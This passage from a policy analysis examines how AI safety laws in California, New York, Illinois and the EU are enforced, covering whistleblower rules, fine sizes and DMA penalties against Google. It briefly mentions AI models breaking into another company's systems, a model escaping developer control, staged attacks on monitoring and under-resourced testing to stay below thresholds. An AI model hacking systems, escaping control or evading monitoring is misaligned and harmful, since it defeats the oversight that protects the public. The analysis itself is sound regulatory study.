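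Outsiders also cannot easily go to court. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). California has no such express ban, although only its attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. Someone might therefore try to sue under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but they would have to show that the practice cost them money or property. Most people could not show such a loss from a threshold that is too high.

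Legislators had reason to be cautious about private lawsuits. If any reader of a safety framework could sue over any sentence in it, developers would have a strong incentive to write fewer and vaguer promises. Giving outsiders a right to a reasoned reply from the attorney general would carry less of this risk, and they would still learn whether an official had considered their evidence.

Article 89 of the EU's AI Act lets companies that build products on another developer's general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about suspected breaches of the Act. These companies would notice missing technical documentation, but most have no reason to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

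### Why catastrophic AI risk has few complainants

An app developer that pays Apple an unlawful fee loses money on every sale, knows who took it, and can show its accounts to the Commission. If an AI developer sets its threshold for biological weapons too high, nobody loses anything until someone uses the model to cause harm, and the future victims do not know beforehand that they will be harmed.

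The developer's customers may benefit from weak safeguards because the model refuses fewer of their requests. Competitors might want to expose a dangerous release, but they may have similar thresholds. Outside researchers can test released models and publish what they find, but they usually cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Hugging Face had good reason to complain about OpenAI's models only after those models had broken into its systems.

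Employees can notice problems much earlier than outsiders. They may know that a team skipped a promised test, that a manager overruled a safety assessment, or that the company raised a threshold just before a release. But they have strong reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares in the company, and reporting a problem could end their careers in a small industry.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity unless they promised never to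 criticise the company. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce those terms.

### Whistleblower protection in California, Illinois and the EU

Since then, California, Illinois and the EU have adopted or extended whistleblower protections that apply to AI developers. California's rules are part of SB 53, and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

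| | Whom the law protects | What they may report | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Monthly updates from large developers on internal reports |
| Illinois | "Covered employees", in provisions that closely follow California's | Catastrophic risks or violations of SB 315 | Monthly updates from large developers on internal reports |
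| EU | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act, the DMA and the GDPR, and conduct that defeats their purpose | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, or up to six from an authority if justified |

Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, as section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code already does. Wilson Sonsini describes the two states' provisions as closely matched, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these three Illinois requirements as going beyond California's protections. Covered employees in Illinois can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Connecticut has adopted comparable protections, with a ban on retaliation that took effect in October 2026.

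New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the AI law doesn't require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel or tell employees what happened to their reports.

#### Whom the rules leave out

California's definition covers a safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not cover a software engineer who happens to discover that a team has switched off monitoring. Another section of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so the engineer would be protected when reporting that the company had broken its own framework, but less so when reporting a danger that the framework allows.

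Contractors are in a weaker position in California because the rules refer to employees. This could matter for outside evaluators, who may learn as much as staff do but work for someone else. The EU's directive expressly includes people who work for contractors and suppliers, but it operates through member states' national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco may be unable to rely on it.

#### Reporting a bad framework

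California's rules protect covered employees even if their employer has fully followed its framework. An employee could tell the attorney general that the company's threshold for biological weapons is far too high, and explain which test results managers ignored. That would be evidence for a review of whether the framework is adequate, which SB 53 otherwise does little to encourage. The attorney general might then find that the company had broken no duty in SB 53 and have to rely on another law, such as the public nuisance law the state is using against OpenAI.

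In the EU, an employee can report conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. For example, an employee could report a company for testing a model with too little computing power so that the model stays below a threshold. The AI Office could then examine whether the company had met its duty to assess the risk. The Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025 and has similar tools for the DMA.

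#### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues who can investigate the problem. Its special protections do not cover reports to journalists. The EU's directive protects some public disclosures, for example when an authority has failed to act appropriately in time or when the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public.

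Anonymity may also offer little protection. If only four people ran a test, managers can probably guess who reported the results, so the rules on retaliation are important. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can sue and recover legal fees, but may still face a long case against a very rich company.

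### The objection that rivals complain strategically

Competitors may complain to slow a rival down. In *BCA urges decisive action against Microsoft following MEPs' concerns over Windows competition*, the Browser Choice Alliance calls Microsoft's compliance with the DMA "belated, reluctant and partial". The alliance's members include Google Chrome, whose owner is a gatekeeper facing similar complaints about Android. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft's tricks to keep users on Edge detailed in new report*, the alliance also commissioned a study that identified ten "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, that Microsoft uses to keep people on Edge.

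A rival's evidence can be accurate even when the rival has a motive for publishing it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has published research on Microsoft's Edge browser by two outside experts on deceptive design. Mozilla's *100 Days Later*, from October 2026, complains that Microsoft still steers people to Edge "everywhere the law lets it". Mozilla has an obvious interest, but anyone with a Windows computer can follow the same steps and see which browser opens. Regulators should be more careful when a rival makes claims that only the accused company could confirm.

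Strategic complaints are a problem mainly because of what they leave out. Browser developers will report a hidden settings menu but have little reason to report a privacy breach that they also commit. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore know far more about disputes between large companies than about harms that no company wants to raise.

An authority with limited staff also needs some way to reject weak complaints. The DMA lets the Commission ignore any complaint, even a valid one. The GDPR gives authorities less freedom. Austria's data protection authority once refused to act for someone who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that a large number of complaints is not excessive in itself, and that the authority must show that the person complaining had an abusive intention.

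AI regulators are unlikely to receive many well-founded complaints about catastrophic risk, but they could use those they get to decide what to inspect first. If a competitor or an employee alleges that a developer's monitoring does not cover some of its AI agents, an embedded evaluator could start by checking those agents, without having to trust whoever made the allegation.

### The objection that publication exposes secrets

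Outsiders can complain about a broken promise only if they know what the developer promised. But developers have good security and commercial reasons to withhold some details, such as the exact requests that defeat a model's filters.

Those reasons are much weaker for the criteria. A developer can announce that its monitoring must stop 48 of 50 staged attacks without describing the attacks. It can also publish the date of each test, who ran it and whether the model passed. A researcher who later gets past the same safeguards could show that the published result should be re-examined.

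Employees can report the details that developers should not publish. Under the EU's directive, someone who meets the conditions for protection may disclose a trade secret if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal a breach. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, so the public will learn something about employees' concerns without seeing the confidential details.

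## Fines, orders and whether compliance pays

Complaints, audits and inspections change a company's conduct only if the company expects to lose more by breaking the rules than by following them. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company compares its gain from a breach, *G*, with the penalty it expects, which is the probability of having to pay, *p*, multiplied by the size of the penalty, *F*. A breach pays when:

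*G* > *p* × *F*

A developer might gain $5 million by skipping a test it promised to run. If it estimates a 10% chance of paying a $20 million fine, the expected penalty is $2 million, so skipping the test is profitable. To make it unprofitable, the state would have to raise the fine above $50 million or the probability above 25%. Audits, inspections and whistleblower protections mostly raise the probability of a fine, while legislators set the maximum amount.

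The model leaves out other consequences of a breach, such as lost customers, staff resignations and lawsuits. According to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026), comparison-shopping firms from Germany to Sweden have already won hundreds of millions from Google, and its latest fines under the DMA could help them and others claim more. PPC Land reports that Google lost £950 million in one such case, which Klarna brought in Stockholm, more than twice what the European Commission fined Google over its search results in July 2026. But bad publicity and lawsuits also depend on someone discovering the breach, so they do little to deter a company that expects to keep it secret.

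The model also treats a company as one person. A manager who earns a bonus for an early launch may have left by the time the company pays the fine. Other managers obey the law because they think they should, or refuse to sign a false statement that could end their careers. Some companies may therefore be deterred by a fine that is too small under the model, while a particular manager may not be deterred even by a large one.

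### The maximum penalties

The last column of the table shows each limit for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The DMA figures are for a gatekeeper with that revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine or civil penalty | With $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million or $3 million |
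| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million or $3 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| GDPR, Article 83 | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for breaching basic principles, including accountability; 2% or €10 million for breaching duties such as the DPIA | $2 billion or $1 billion |
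| DMA, Article 30 | 10% of worldwide turnover; 20% for a similar breach on the same service within eight years | $5 billion or $10 billion |

New York's legislature originally approved limits of $10 million and $30 million, but the amended RAISE Act cut both by 90%.

For the company in the table, $1 million is 0.002% of annual revenue, or about ten minutes' worth. If following its framework delayed 1% of its revenue by one day, the delay would affect about $1.4 million. The company would lose less than that, since some customers would pay a day later and it would save some costs.

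A longer delay gives the company a much stronger reason to break its promise. If its framework requires safeguards that take six months to build, and the new model would bring in 1% of the company's revenue, releasing the model immediately would add $250 million in sales over those six months. If 30% of that is profit, the company gains $75 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The AI Act's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would deter it if it thought the chance of paying was more than 5%.

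California's attorney general could ask for more than $1 million in total, because the limit applies to each violation. The law firm Steptoe's examples of violations include failing to publish a framework, make the required disclosures or report an incident, so one episode could produce several. But SB 53 does not specify how to count them. If a company skips a promised test on a model that a million people then use, a court might find one violation or very many. It would take 75 violations, each with the maximum $1 million penalty, to cancel out a $75 million gain.

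### What Google paid

A high limit on fines deters companies only if they believe the regulator will use it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a worldwide turnover of about €356.5 billion in 2025, so the Commission could have fined it up to €35.7 billion over its search results. The Commission fined it €460 million, or 0.13% of turnover. ComplexDiscovery calculates that even with the separate €430 million fine over Google's app store, the total was about one fortieth of the maximum for a single breach.

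The search breach had lasted about 28 months, so the fine equals roughly €530,000 a day, or about 0.05% of Google's daily turnover. If favouring its own services earned Google more than that, it profited from the breach, not counting any lawsuits. The Commission did not have to find out how much Google gained. Article 30 of the DMA requires it to consider a breach's gravity, duration and recurrence when it sets a fine, but does not mention the company's gain.

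The Commission kept the fine low partly because this was one of its first decisions under the DMA, PPC Land reports. It rejected Google's argument that the novelty of the case ruled out any fine, and found that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Commission has left itself considerable room to impose larger fines later. For now, companies still have reason to expect fines far below the limit. If the developer in the earlier example expected a fine of 0.13% of its revenue, it would expect to pay $65 million, less than the $75 million it could gain.

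Penalties can also take years to become final. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in July 2026 that it had upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion, eight years after the Commission's decision (*Google Android*, 2026). Google can gain less by delaying payment of its DMA search fine, because an appeal does not suspend the three-month payment deadline and late payment incurs interest, although Google can provide a financial guarantee instead of paying by the deadline. But a manager deciding today whether to break a rule may not care much about a fine due in the 2030s.

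Political pressure could reduce the expected penalty further. Foo's *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* reports that President Trump threatened an investigation into the EU's "robbing" of American companies. It is hard to tell how much such threats affect the Commission, which fined Google anyway.

### Orders to change the conduct

A company can treat a fine as the price of a breach, but an order requires it to stop. The Commission's July decisions ordered Google to end both breaches within 60 days and not repeat them. If Google does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until Google complies.

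These payments can reach 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For Alphabet, that would be about €49 million a day, so the total would exceed the search fine within ten days. A breach that was profitable at €530,000 a day would very probably become unprofitable. But the Commission has to adopt another decision before the payments start, and they do not take away what the company gained before then.

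Article 18 of the DMA also lets the Commission investigate a gatekeeper for systematic non-compliance after three non-compliance decisions within eight years. If the gatekeeper has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose remedies, including forcing it to sell part of its business or temporarily banning it from buying other companies. Google received two of the three decisions needed for such an investigation on the same day in July.

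#### Withdrawing an AI model

Article 93 of the AI Act empowers the Commission to order changes to a general-purpose AI model, restrict it or withdraw it. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding, so the developer can no longer revise or drop it at will.

Withdrawing a model from the EU can cost its developer more than any fine. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, including $5 billion from one model in the EU, would lose more sales in four months of that model's withdrawal than it would pay under the AI Act's maximum fine. But the Commission may hesitate to order the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and businesses depend on. Withdrawal also does not protect Europeans from someone who uses the model elsewhere to plan a cyberattack, or from a model that escapes its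 developer's control during internal use.

California has no comparable power under SB 53, which provides only a civil penalty when a developer departs from its framework. To stop a release, the attorney general would have to seek a court order under another law, such as the state's unfair competition law or the public nuisance law it is using in its case against OpenAI. A court might act too slowly to prevent the harm, especially if the developer announces the model on the day of its release.

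### Whether Google met the deadline

Google changed its European search page on 8 September 2026, within the 60 days. The Commission did not publish the date when it notified Google, but the 60 days would end on 21 September if counted from the decision. On the day of the decision, Google rejected the findings and said it was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land (2026).

The new page puts one specialised search engine, such as a hotel comparison site, at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a carousel of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants, without features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. On the app store decision, Google told Foo that it had already updated its programme for outside offers.

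Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, describes the rollout as "a deadline being met, not a change of heart". Google acted in time, but that does not establish that the new page ends the breach. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced either that the page complies or that Google must make periodic payments.

Google called the change the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history. It said tests with millions of European users had shown widespread dissatisfaction, because people had to retype their queries. It also said earlier changes under the DMA had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Stanciuc points out that all these figures come from Google.

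Google may be right that the page is worse, but the result is partly due to its own design, since the Commission had let it choose between giving competitors' services the same prominence as its own and removing its own. A company that opposes a law has some reason to comply in a way that annoys users and then blame the regulator. The Commission can demand Google's test results and ask whether it also tried designs that users liked better.

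### Whether penalties lead developers to promise less

Under the state AI laws, a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by taking more care or by promising less. The laws may therefore punish companies that make more ambitious commitments and encourage others to make vague ones.

SB 53's penalties are probably too small by themselves to make developers promise much less. If a developer sees a 5% chance that it will break a particular promise and pay the full $1 million, the promise costs it $50,000 in expected penalties. It may worry much more about legal fees, having to hand internal documents to the attorney general, and headlines saying that it broke the law. With a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, the same promise would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $75 million in expected penalties. So if California raised its penalties without changing what a framework must contain,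 it would deter more breaches but also give developers a much stronger reason to promise less.

#### What the rewritten frameworks show

The best evidence for the worry is that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal commitments in separate documents from their main safety policies. OpenAI's two documents describe the same hacking dangers, but the one it wrote for regulators is less specific about safeguards. That document does add tiers for loss of control, so the law may have encouraged OpenAI to cover more subjects but commit to less on each.

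Other changes are weaker evidence that the threat of fines leads developers to promise less. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but that commitment was in a policy that it considers voluntary. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted the law, so developers evidently weaken their promises even without the threat of a fine.

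Two companies are too few to settle the question. A researcher could learn more by scoring every developer's documents from before and after January 2026 against the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, then comparing developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't. If only the covered developers' documents became vaguer, the law would be a likely cause. The researcher would have to score legally required and voluntary documents separately, because a developer could keep its ambitious promises but move them to voluntary documents, where the state can't enforce them.

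#### Minimum content rules

Legislators can limit this problem by deciding what a framework must promise. The state laws already do so weakly, by listing the subjects a framework must cover. A developer cannot avoid liability by leaving out a required subject, but it can say very little about each one.

A stronger rule could require developers to specify, for each named danger, a measurable threshold, the test that detects it, the safeguards that follow, and what they will do if the test is inconclusive. That last requirement would have mattered for GPT-5.3-Codex, since OpenAI had no robust test of the model's autonomy. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already agree to much of this. A developer could still set its threshold too high, so for the worst dangers the state might have to set a limit itself, as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for coal dust.

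Minimum rules have drawbacks too. Officials may require a test that soon becomes outdated, and developers may treat the minimum as all they are expected to do. To encourage developers to promise more, a law could impose the full penalty for falling below the minimum but a lower one for breaking a promise that went beyond it, if the developer announced and explained the departure before releasing the model. A developer could abuse this by promising a great deal, enjoying the praise and then backing out. But the public and the attorney general would find out before the release, whereas SB 53 lets a developer wait up to 30 days to publish a change to its framework.
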